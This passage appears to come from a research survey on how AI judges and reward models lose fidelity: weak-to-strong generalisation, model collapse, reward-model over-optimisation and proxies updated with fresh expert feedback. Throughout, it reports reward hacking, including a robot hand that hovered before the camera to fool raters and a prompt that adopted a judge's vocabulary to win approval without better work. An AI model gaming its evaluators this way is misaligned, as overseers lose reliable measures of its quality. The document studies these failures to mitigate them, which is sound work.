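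The misfit is useful to developers because they can measure it without an expert. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that the student can represent the expert's judgement. A student too crude to do so also misfits its teacher, and may be discarding correct information. A student flexible enough to copy its teacher exactly has no misfit and gains nothing. Charikar and colleagues allow for a student that can only approximate the expert and sees limited data, but this adds error terms. The terms for limited data shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them takes sixteen times as many labels. Convexity holds when developers train only a network's last linear layer, but usually not when they train all of it. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification.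 It also replaces convexity of the whole set with mixtures of several strong models, which adds an error that vanishes as the number of models grows.

The student's error also depends on how long it trains. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies two-layer networks in which only the second layer learns. The student first learns the broad pattern in its teacher's labels and only later the finer mistakes. If training stops at the right moment, the student's error can fall to roughly the square of the teacher's, but no lower. A teacher that misses 10 per cent of the variation in the true scores could have a student that misses about 1 per cent. If training continues indefinitely, the student ends up reproducing the teacher.

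Their setting is favourable, since the teacher learned from perfect labels and errs only because it is small, while the student is infinitely wide. The results also rest on a mathematical approximation that they checked in simulations but did not prove for these networks. Even in this setting, if the target mixes simple and complex patterns, each may need a different stopping time, which reduces the gain. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against overtraining on a weak teacher's labels, and finds that the teacher's accuracy and calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy) limit the student's performance in classification.

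A student can also contribute knowledge of its own. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show in a simple model that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and rely on its broader pretraining for the hard ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) similarly attributes gains to knowledge that teacher and student don't share. In a chain of near-identical judges, each student has little such knowledge to add. Making each student larger than its teacher doesn't guarantee progress either. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that passing a skill up through intermediate model sizes worked slightly worse than teaching the largest model directly.

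### Label noise and flawed raters

Neural networks have learned to recognise handwritten digits well from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to concluding from this that flawed human ratings will make AI systems only slightly worse. He argues that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a model that learns to predict their ratings accurately will learn the errors as well.

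The result with digits follows from averaging. If the twenty noisy labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, two of them are correct by chance. With the one clean label added, the right digit has three of the 21 labels and each wrong digit has two, so the right digit is still the most common. With yes/no labels, the same mixture would have 11 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Learning would still be possible, but by the formula above it would take 441 times as many labels.

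Systematic errors can do far more damage than random ones, even at a much lower rate. For example, a rater might label 60 per cent of sevens as ones and make no other mistakes. If a tenth of the images are sevens, only 6 per cent of the labels are wrong. But because most sevens are labelled as ones, a student that adopts the majority label for each shape reads every seven as a one, and is wrong on 10 per cent of the images, compared with the rater's 6 per cent.

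Yudkowsky is therefore right that tolerance of random noise helps little when errors are systematic. But a student will not necessarily learn those errors. In 2015 Paul Christiano described two kinds of video classifier, one that predicts what label a person would give and one that recognises what is in the video. They agree on ordinary videos but could differ on one that shows only an offer of $100 to anybody who labels it an apple. Training data seldom include such cases, so both classifiers fit the labels about equally well, and which one results depends on the network and how it is trained.

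A student model might correct its teacher's systematic errors or reproduce them. A model pretrained on a great deal of text may already represent good writing better than any rater's labels describe it, and could learn to use that representation. But the same pretraining also makes it better at predicting what raters will overlook. In the film-review test, the student corrected most of the errors on negative reviews but did no better than its teacher on positive ones. Developers therefore have to measure how a student handles systematic errors in each case.

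Accuracy on a fixed set of digits also does not measure the effect of training a policy against the student. In an early OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which made human raters think it had succeeded.

### Model collapse

Most of the theory about long chains concerns models that learn from text or images generated by earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023 for the decline that can result. According to Ott's summary in *Context Collapse* (2025), rare patterns disappear first, while average performance still looks stable. Later generations produce an increasingly narrow range of outputs and can eventually produce nonsense.

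Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, analyse a simplified version that happens to resemble a chain of judges quite closely. A linear model learns to predict a score from d features, using T examples whose labels contain random noise with variance σ². Its predictions for the same examples, plus fresh noise of the same size, become the labels for the next model. The inputs never change. If each round's labels replace the previous ones, the expected error after n rounds, beyond the unavoidable noise, is

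n × σ²d / (T − d − 1),

a formula they take from earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues. If each model instead trains on all the labels produced so far, including the original ones, they show that the error is

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × σ²d / (T − d − 1).

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.645), because the labels from round i make up only 1/i of the data when they are added. Their noise therefore shifts the model by 1/i as much and adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error. After ten rounds, replacing the labels multiplies the first model's error by 10, while accumulating them multiplies it by only 1.55. Having more data explains only part of this difference. If a developer discards the old labels and generates i times as many new ones in round i as in round 1, the factor after ten rounds is about 2.9 and keeps growing without limit.

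Gerstgrasser and colleagues found much the same in small language models trained on children's stories. Test loss rose over the rounds when new stories replaced the old ones, but not when the stories accumulated. In a model that generated pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it.

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends both results, when there are many examples, to a broad family of statistical models that includes logistic regression, the standard way to predict yes/no labels. Suppose each generation has 1,000 new labels, and the first model is trained on real ones. If new labels replace the old ones, the fifth model is as accurate as one trained on 200 real labels. If the labels accumulate, the fifth model is as accurate as one trained on 683 real labels, and later models never fall below the equivalent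 of about 608.

These results assume that every model has the right form and that its errors average out to zero. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation also prevents collapse for a wider class of models under standard assumptions. It also constructs examples, which it describes as artificial, where collapse happens arbitrarily fast when those assumptions don't hold. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that in regression problems some harm generally persists unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks towards zero. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that biased estimation speeds up collapse.

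The formula's own logic shows why bias matters so much. Suppose every judge after the first adds the same error b to its labels, for example by taking b more points off stories with sad endings. Errors that always point in the same direction add up directly, so with accumulated labels the total after n rounds is

b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n),

which grows without limit, though very slowly. After ten rounds it is about 1.9b, compared with 9b if each round replaces the last. Keeping the old labels is therefore well worth doing, but it doesn't put a ceiling on systematic error.

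Adding fresh expert labels in every round limits the error. If the expert supplies a share α of each round's labels, spread evenly over all kinds of output, and the student averages them with the previous judge's labels, the error settles at b × (1 − α) / α. With 20 per cent expert labels, that is 4b. A chain that only accumulates labels takes 83 rounds to drift that far, so over a few rounds, keeping all the earlier labels can be both better and cheaper than adding expert ones, though doing both is ideal.

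### How recursive labels differ from recursive text

When each language model trains only on text generated by the previous one, rare words can disappear permanently. If a word happens not to appear in one generation's text, a model that simply counts words will give it a probability of zero, so later models will never generate it. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) proves for a simple statistical model of language that training only on synthetic text always leads to collapse.

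Errors can build up even if every model learns perfectly. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) studies image generators that turn noise into a picture step by step. Developers stop the process slightly early for numerical reasons, which leaves a little blur. When each generation learns from the previous one's pictures, the blur builds up and removes fine structure before coarse structure. If a constant share α of the training pictures in each round is real, the output settles into a mixture of pictures that have been blurred 1/α times on average, or five times if 20 per cent are real.

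A chain of judges avoids this problem as long as the outputs it grades come from outside the chain. A judge may grade rare stories badly, but it doesn't remove them from the next judge's training set. Dey and Donoho likewise hold the distribution of inputs fixed in their analysis and let only the labels change.

Judges can also avoid much of the random noise that drives collapse in the linear model. Text generators usually pick words partly at random, whereas a judge can always report its most likely verdict or average several gradings. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave labelling without randomness to future work, but in their linear model each student would fit its teacher's labels exactly and become a copy, so the error would stay the same. Students trained with a penalty on large weights do change. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite an analysis by Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett in which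 repeated copying at first reduced overfitting but eventually shrank all predictions to zero.

In practice, the next judge often grades the outputs of a policy trained on the first judge's labels. If the first judge marks down sad endings, that policy will write fewer of them, so the next judge will see few of the stories that an expert could have used to expose the mistake.

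## Experiments on a fixed proxy: how fidelity falls as the outputs change

A policy trained against an imperfect proxy can get worse while its score rises, but the theory doesn't predict when the decline will begin. To find out, researchers have to keep asking the expert to judge the policy's outputs throughout training. With human experts, this takes many labels because each measurement needs a large sample of judgements.

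### The gold-and-proxy design

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of the expert. Researchers call it the gold model, although no person checks its labels. The gold model scores pairs of outputs from the policy and labels the higher-scoring one as better. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learns from these comparisons. The researchers then optimise the policy against the proxy alone and have the gold model score its outputs along the way. The gold scores don't influence the policy, so they show how an expert who stopped labelling before this optimisation began would have scored the later outputs.

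The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. All of them came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but later studies have kept the design. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers held out 10,000 of these to test the proxies.

They optimised the policy by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n selection. In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n outputs and the proxy selects the one it scores highest, so the policy's weights never change. They measured how far each method moved the policy using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the natural logarithm of each output's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the starting policy. For best-of-n selection, this is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for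 n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

### The over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the gold scores well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the gold model's average score is

best-of-n selection: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d),

where a and b depend on the proxy. Roughly speaking, a describes how much optimisation helps at first and b how quickly the proxy's errors use up the benefit. The second formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

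The gain peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n selection, the slope is a − 2bd, so the gain peaks at d = a / (2b), where it equals a² / (4b), and falls back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, so the gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b × d, and falls back to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance.

With the made-up values a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n selection peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 outputs per prompt, with a gain of 1.25. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion outputs per prompt, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. This logarithmic slowdown doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. In these experiments, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew in proportion to the steps.

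The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own scores.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the peak came later and was higher. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a hardly depended on the proxy's size, which makes the peak very sensitive to b. If a 9 per cent fall in b raises a/b from 3 to 3.3, the peak moves 35 per cent further out and rises by 23 per cent. The policy's size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

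Penalizing the policy for drifting from its starting point didn't help much either. The penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, but didn't raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but repeating the same ones four times did not.

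Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, looked for a formula for the effect of data, which the earlier study had not found. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The peak gain grew roughly in line with √(log M). Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by only 41 per cent.

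They derive the formula from a simple model in which the quality of each output is an independent draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs and give no information about any others, so however hard one optimises, the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2M. The best of m draws lies at most about σ√(2 log m) above the average, where σ is the standard deviation of quality. The model is crude, because real proxies do generalise to outputs they haven't seen, but the formula fitted very well, with R² (the share of the variation that a formula explains) between 0.97 and 0.99 when the labels were free of noise. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990 compared with 0.992. When random noise reversed a third of the labels, the same pattern held, though less tightly.

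In practice, the permitted KL divergence should grow with log M, where M is the number of expert labels, so a developer who buys ten times as many labels should let the policy move only slightly further. Aouad and colleagues tested this with best-of-n selection and by reweighting sampled outputs, which imitates reinforcement learning, but they didn't train a policy or use human preferences.

### Why the true score turns down

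Random error alone would not produce these curves. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that a rise in the proxy's score then brings, on average, a rise in the true score equal to the share

Var(true score) / (Var(true score) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real, so the true score never falls. A decline needs another cause, and they attribute it mainly to outputs unlike the ones the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after this has stopped helping. They had seen policies do this in other experiments.

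Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example small enough to calculate by hand. A policy has only five possible outputs:

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The proxy is nearly right about the three common outputs and badly wrong about the two rare ones. Best-of-n selection returns output 3 if none of the n outputs is a 4 or a 5 and at least one is a 3. With n = 8, the probability is 0.96⁸ − 0.80⁸ = 0.55. The same reasoning gives the other probabilities, and from them the average scores and the correlation between proxy and true reward on the outputs that are returned:

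| n | Output 3 | Outputs 4 and 5 | Average proxy score | Average true reward | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 4% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 44% | 15% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 55% | 28% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 64 | 7% | 93% | 0.93 | 0.35 | −1.00 |
| 1,024 | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.10 | −1.00 |

Selection first replaces the worthless output 1 with better ones, and the true reward more than doubles. Then it starts replacing the excellent output 3 with the overrated outputs 4 and 5. The proxy's scores for the five outputs stay fixed, but their correlation with the true reward falls from 0.93 to −1 because the mix of outputs changes. The true reward peaks where the correlation reaches zero, as expected from Ye and Benton's approximation.

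The true reward can also fall from the start. Wahi tries a second proxy, which gives the worthless but common output 1 a score of 0.90. Picking the higher-scoring of two outputs then lowers the true reward from 0.31 to 0.18, and picking from more outputs lowers it further. Limiting how far the optimiser can move the policy doesn't reliably help. A method that could shift the probabilities in only one way, and by a limited amount, ended with a true reward of 0.603 under the first proxy but 0.042 under the second, whose error lay close to the starting point. In other cases, the true score hardly changes. In a production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the precision with which the system identified defects stayed the same.

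### Agreement as a guide to safe optimisation

Developers usually choose a proxy by how often it agrees with the expert on held-out pairs. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that this test is useful. Proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons tended to withstand optimisation about equally well, whether they reached that loss through larger size or more data. But all the proxies were of one type and learned from the same gold model.

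In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) used three proxies that agreed with the gold model on 73.6, 85.7 and 95.2 per cent of pairs. They used the middle one for their main comparison of training methods, the weakest for a stress test and the strongest as a sanity check. The policy was a small language model with half a billion parameters.

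The proxy's agreement rate of 85.7 per cent did not prevent over-optimisation. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the gold score peaked at 1.20 above its starting value. With group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each output with others on the same prompt, it peaked at 1.27. The paper's own method had the highest peak, 1.43. It assumes that the true reward may differ from the proxy's by a certain amount, and limits how far the policy could fall short of the best policy under any such reward. A related method that protects the policy's worst-case score instead of limiting this shortfall reached only 0.79. The proxy's agreement rate was the same for all four methods, so a developer can't predict the improvement from that rate alone.

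The proxy's own score was no more reliable. When the gold score peaked, the proxy score had risen by 2.80 for GRPO and 2.53 for the new method, although the gold model rated the new method's outputs higher.

Wahi's example shows that even higher agreement does not guarantee that a proxy will stay accurate as the outputs change. The first proxy correctly ranks 94 per cent of pairs of different outputs drawn from the starting policy, but it ranks almost every such pair the wrong way round when the outputs are selected from 64 candidates.

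### Ensembles of proxies

If one proxy overrates an unusual output, another may not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxies on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training data. They then combined the five scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty that grows with the variance among the five.

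Suppose four proxies score one story 70 and the fifth mistakenly scores it 95, while all five score another story 74. The averages are 75 and 74, so averaging ranks the first story higher because of one proxy's mistake. Taking the lowest score ranks the second story higher, as does a large enough penalty for disagreement.

Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and a policy with 1.4 billion. In some experiments they reversed 25 per cent of the labels, since human annotators often disagree at least that much. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 outputs per prompt, neither taking the lowest score nor penalising disagreement led to over-optimisation, with or without the reversed labels. The final gold score was up to about 30 per cent higher than with a single proxy with clean labels, and up to about 75 per cent higher with noisy ones. Simple averaging did lead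 to over-optimisation with noisy labels.

Ensembles were less effective in reinforcement learning. The two cautious methods slowed over-optimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the starting policy. This combination did not noticeably reduce performance. A single proxy needed a penalty twenty times as large, which substantially reduced the final gold score.

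The benchmark by Wang and colleagues is less favourable to ensembles. Averaging an ensemble gave a peak gold score of 0.94 and penalising disagreement gave 1.00, while plain PPO with a single proxy reached 1.20. The two studies may still be compatible. Wang and colleagues used no drift penalty, which Coste and colleagues had found necessary to stop over-optimisation, and they reported the peak of each curve rather than the score at the end of training. An ensemble that slows the decline can improve the final score without raising the peak. A developer who knows when to stop training may therefore gain little from an ensemble, but few developers know this, because it requires continual measurements by the expert. Wang and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

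Ensembles work by exposing disagreement, so they can't correct a systematic error that all the members share. Wahi makes the same point about panels of AI judges, which may all favour long answers or familiar phrases. The wrong labels in the experiment were random, which made it a favourable test of ensembles.

### What a gold model can't show

All of these experiments are limited by the fact that the gold model is itself a learned model. The curves show how the gold model scores the policy's outputs. Gao and colleagues point out that their design does not cover a second source of over-optimisation, the gap between the labels and what people really want. If the gold model also overrates long answers, the proxy learns the same fault from its labels, and the gold score will rise as the answers get longer.

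The gold model and the proxy may also share faults that don't come from the labels, for instance because they learned from similar text before becoming reward models. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models for both, and Wang and colleagues used two sizes of DeBERTa-v3, an older language model. Shared faults make the proxy look more faithful than a human expert would judge it to be, so real quality could start to decline earlier than the curves show. Aouad and colleagues took their gold model and proxies from different families, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

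The experiments may also overstate the decline, because a heavily optimised policy writes outputs that are unfamiliar to the gold model too, and the gold model may score some of them too low. The evidence therefore supports the shape of the curves better than the exact position of the peak. Gao and colleagues add that their policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the formulas may not hold for policies that can.

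### Judging newer and stronger models

A judge's fidelity can also fall because developers start using it on a newer model, even if no model is optimised against it. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* using questions with known answers, so they didn't need a gold model. Their main results come from DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems.

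The study divided nine language models into two groups. The four weak models solved 17 to 26 per cent of the problems on a single attempt, and the five strong ones solved 42 to 50 per cent. The strong models were mostly newer, but Ministral-8B, released in October 2024, was in the weak group, and Qwen2.5-7B, released a month earlier, was in the strong one. The study is therefore better evidence about the effect of a model's strength than about the effect of its age.

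For each problem, the researchers paired a correct response with an incorrect one from the same model, and the judge had to pick the correct one. They fine-tuned three language models as judges on responses from either the weak group or the strong group, using three training recipes. The first taught the judge to imitate correct gradings written by a teacher model, the second used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make it prefer correct gradings to incorrect ones, and the third combined the two.

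Every judge trained on weak responses was less accurate on strong ones. Across the three models and three recipes, the drop ranged from 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges trained on strong responses did better on the same test, by 0.3 to 2.0 points with imitation alone and by 4.0 to 7.6 points with the recipes that used DPO.

Eight of the nine judges trained on strong models' responses were more accurate on strong responses than on weak ones. The mismatch between training and test responses therefore seems to matter more than how hard the responses are to judge.

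The mismatch did less harm when judges trained on strong responses evaluated weak ones. These judges scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on weak responses, so a developer who replaces an old judge with one trained on newer responses loses little on the older models. Singh and colleagues also used DPO to train the old judge further on strong responses, which removed most or all of its disadvantage on two of the three models and about half of it on the third.

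The judges often lost more accuracy on new questions than on responses from new models. The researchers tested each judge on new responses to questions from its training set and on responses to unseen questions. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by 2.1 to 10.2 points. The largest judge, with 24 billion parameters, generally lost the most. The judges may have learned something about the answers to the training questions, which would help them grade any response to those questions. A developer who tests a judge on new responses to training questions is therefore likely to overestimate its fidelity on new questions.

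## Experiments on a proxy updated with new expert feedback

A proxy loses fidelity as the policy's outputs become less like the ones it learned from. The obvious remedy is to ask the expert to judge some of the new outputs, update the proxy and carry on training. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate how much this would help. Suppose the policy moves a total distance d from its starting point, again measured as the square root of the KL divergence, in k equal stages with a new proxy for each. If every stage follows the original curve from its beginning, it gains (d/k) × (a − b × log(d/k)), so the k stages together give

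gain = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k).

k stages add b × d × log k compared with a single stage of the same total length. Two stages add 0.69 × b × d, three add 1.10 × b × d and four add 1.39 × b × d, so each extra round of expert labels adds less than the one before. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same across stages and that the distances can be added together. It must also fail once the stages become very short.

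Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small open models. In each round, a gold model compared pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, a new proxy learned from the comparisons, and the policy trained against that proxy. The gap between the proxy's and the gold model's scores narrowed with each round. The gains flattened after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

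Fresh labels helped even when the amount of training data didn't grow. In one version, the proxy was trained only on the latest round's labels, so it had no more data in round four than in round one. The policy's gold score stayed positive at KL divergences above 200, where the first round's policy had fallen below zero. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked even better.

Restarting each round from the original policy gave the best results. When each round instead continued from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. A policy can retain what it learned from the old proxy even after new labels have corrected the proxy.

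### Ye and Benton's two tasks

Ye and Benton tried the same remedy on longer and more subjective tasks, and collected written critiques instead of comparisons. In the first task, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote stories of about 1,000 words on suggested topics, with 500 topics for training and 150 for evaluation. Qwen3-8B also served as the proxy, and Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the expert.

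In the second task, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, read proposals for research projects on AI alignment. For each one, it wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment that one person could finish in about a week. Haiku was also the proxy, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. The proposals came from two programmes that train AI safety researchers, with about 300 used for training and 60 for testing.

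Direct training on the expert's scores raised the average story by 39 points out of 100 and the average plan by 18. Ye and Benton use these gains as the yardstick for everything else:

performance gap recovered = gain with the method / gain with direct training on the expert's scores.

A method that improves the stories by 31 points therefore recovers about 80 per cent of the gap. This measure involves some judgement, because direct training eventually made the outputs near-copies of one another, and the researchers chose the cutoff by hand.

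The researchers first gave the unmodified proxy the same grading prompt as the expert and trained the policy against its scores. This recovered 8 per cent of the gap for stories and 39 per cent for plans, or about 3 and 7 points. Both results relied on the expert's grades to decide when to stop training. Every 50 to 100 steps, the expert graded some of the policy's outputs, and the researchers stopped at the first decline in these grades and went back to the previous checkpoint. Using the expert's feedback only to improve the policy's own prompt, without any training, recovered none of the gap for stories and 25 per cent for plans.

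### Updating the proxy's prompt

The easiest way to update a proxy is to rewrite its instructions. Ye and Benton chose the grading prompts that best matched the expert on the current policy's outputs, then trained the policy against the proxy for 50 steps. The expert then graded 100 new outputs. If the expert's average grade had not fallen by more than a standard deviation, training continued for another 50 steps. Otherwise, they wrote new grading prompts for the current outputs. They pooled all the expert's gradings, so that those collected to detect over-optimisation could later help them choose a prompt.

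With rubrics, this recovered up to 35 per cent of the gap for stories, using about 3,000 expert gradings, roughly a fiftieth as many as direct training. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first set of rubrics. Under later sets, almost every story soon scored near the maximum, which left the policy little to learn from. Ye and Benton interpret this to mean that once a policy has trained against a proxy, it becomes hard to correct the proxy's judgement by changing only the proxy's instructions.

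For plans, the rubrics brought no benefit. They also recovered about 35 per cent, with one-thirtieth as many gradings as direct training, but the unmodified proxy had already recovered 39 per cent.

Putting five complete gradings into the prompt as examples helped little on either task. Giving each story topic its own prompt, with two graded stories on that topic as examples, worked better. This recovered about 35 per cent with about 5,000 gradings, but the expert's scores levelled off after a couple of rounds and later dropped sharply when the stories became extremely long and started switching languages. Separate rubrics for each topic had almost no effect, and neither kind of separate prompt helped with the plans.

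### Fine-tuning the proxy

Fine-tuning recovered much more of the gap. Ye and Benton trained the proxy on the expert's complete gradings of the starting policy's outputs, then trained the policy against the proxy. At fixed intervals, they collected new expert gradings of the current policy's outputs, trained the proxy on those too, and resumed training the policy. They used the same schedule for context distillation, the variant in which the proxy sees the expert's critique and writes its own grading.

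| Task and method | Gradings at the start | Gradings per update | Policy steps between updates | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, largest budget | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Stories, middle budget | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Stories, smallest budget | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Stories, context distillation | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Plans, larger budget | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
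| Plans, smaller budget | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

For stories, full recovery took about a third as many expert gradings as direct training, and 80 per cent recovery took as little as a twentieth. For plans, full recovery took about a tenth. Story runs with fewer gradings fell short of full recovery mainly because training became unstable in later rounds. Ye and Benton think better settings might prevent this.

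These are still large numbers for a human expert. At ten minutes per grading, the smallest budget would take 500 hours before training begins and another 250 hours for each update. That is feasible for a team of specialists but not for one busy expert. Starting with far fewer gradings isn't an easy solution, because in the story task the proxy's agreement with the expert dropped early on, and the drop disappeared only with more gradings and several passes over them.

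To test whether the updates had improved the proxy, the researchers trained a new policy against each of the proxies from the first three rounds. Training against the second- or third-round proxy recovered the whole gap, but training against the first-round proxy did not. All three proxies matched the expert about equally well near the starting policy, but after several hundred training steps the later two matched the expert better. The later proxies had been trained on more gradings in total, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of more data from that of newer data. The result is consistent with Wolf and colleagues' finding that fresh labels helped even when their number didn't increase.

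### Written critiques and bare scores

For the story task, Ye and Benton also trained a scalar reward model on the expert's scores alone, using as many graded stories as the largest fine-tuning budget. Each update restored the model's agreement with the expert on the current policy's stories, but the policy then over-optimised within 200 steps and agreement fell steeply. The proxy trained on full gradings withstood much longer stretches of training.

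The reason the critiques helped is less certain. Ye and Benton cite earlier work suggesting that written feedback contains more information than a number. For example, two stories might both get 62 points, one because the plot makes no sense and the other because the prose is full of clichés. A scalar model is trained on the same label for both and has to infer which features matter from thousands of other stories, whereas the critiques state the faults directly. A proxy that has learned to detect those faults might also recognise them in stories unlike any in its training data.

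But the proxy trained on full gradings also wrote a critique before each score, which the scalar model did not. The extra robustness might come from that reasoning, whatever the training labels contained. Training a proxy to reason before it scores, but rewarding it only for matching the expert's numbers, would test this. Ye and Benton tested critiques without scores, but did not run this test. The scalar model also used training settings chosen for the written gradings, which may not have suited it. The experiment is good evidence for their whole method over a standard scalar model, but weaker evidence that the words in the labels made the difference.

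### Advantage correlation

Ye and Benton wanted to predict how useful a proxy would be without running the training. Their approximation for a small training step assumes that each output's probability changes by η × probability × proxy's advantage. Multiplying each change by the expert's score and adding up the results gives the change in the expert's average score. Because the proxy's advantages average zero, one can replace the expert's scores with the expert's advantages without changing the total:

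change in the expert's average score = η × average of (expert's advantage × proxy's advantage).

Take four equally likely stories on the same topic:

| Story | Proxy's advantage | Expert's score | Expert's advantage | Product of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | 60 | −6 | 48 |
| 2 | −4 | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +4 | 64 | −2 | −8 |
| 4 | +8 | 74 | +8 | 64 |

The average product is 26. If η is 0.01, the probabilities change from 25 per cent each to 23, 24, 26 and 27 per cent, and the expert's average score rises from 66 to 66.26. The expert rates the third story below average, but the proxy's error makes it more likely. The proxy is still right often enough for the expert's average score to rise.

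The advantage correlation is this average product divided by the product of the standard deviations of the two sets of advantages. Here it is 26 / (6.3 × 5.1) = 0.81.

The measure was useful for choosing between similar proxies, since rubrics with a higher correlation at the start usually led to a larger recovered gap. It was much less reliable for comparing different kinds of proxy. Some prompts with worked examples had a high correlation, yet the policy over-optimised against them sooner than against rubrics. The proxies from successive rounds of fine-tuning had similar correlations near the starting policy, but the policy could reach full recovery only when trained against the later ones.

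In later rounds with rubrics, the correlation was also sometimes positive even though the expert's average score fell. One possible reason is that Ye and Benton average the correlation over prompts with equal weight. Their training algorithm rescales the proxy's advantages on each prompt to a common spread, so the predicted change for a prompt is proportional to its correlation times the standard deviation of the expert's scores on that prompt. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 on a prompt where the expert's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and −0.3 on another where it is 10 points. The average correlation is 0.15, but the predicted changes are proportional to +1.2 and −3, so the expert's average score should fall.

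This can't be the whole explanation, because a more direct estimate was also too optimistic. Ye and Benton compared the actual change in the policy's weights with the direction that would have raised the expert's score. This estimate overwhelmingly predicted improvement, even while the expert's score was falling. At one point where it correctly predicted a decline, the actual decline was much larger than predicted.

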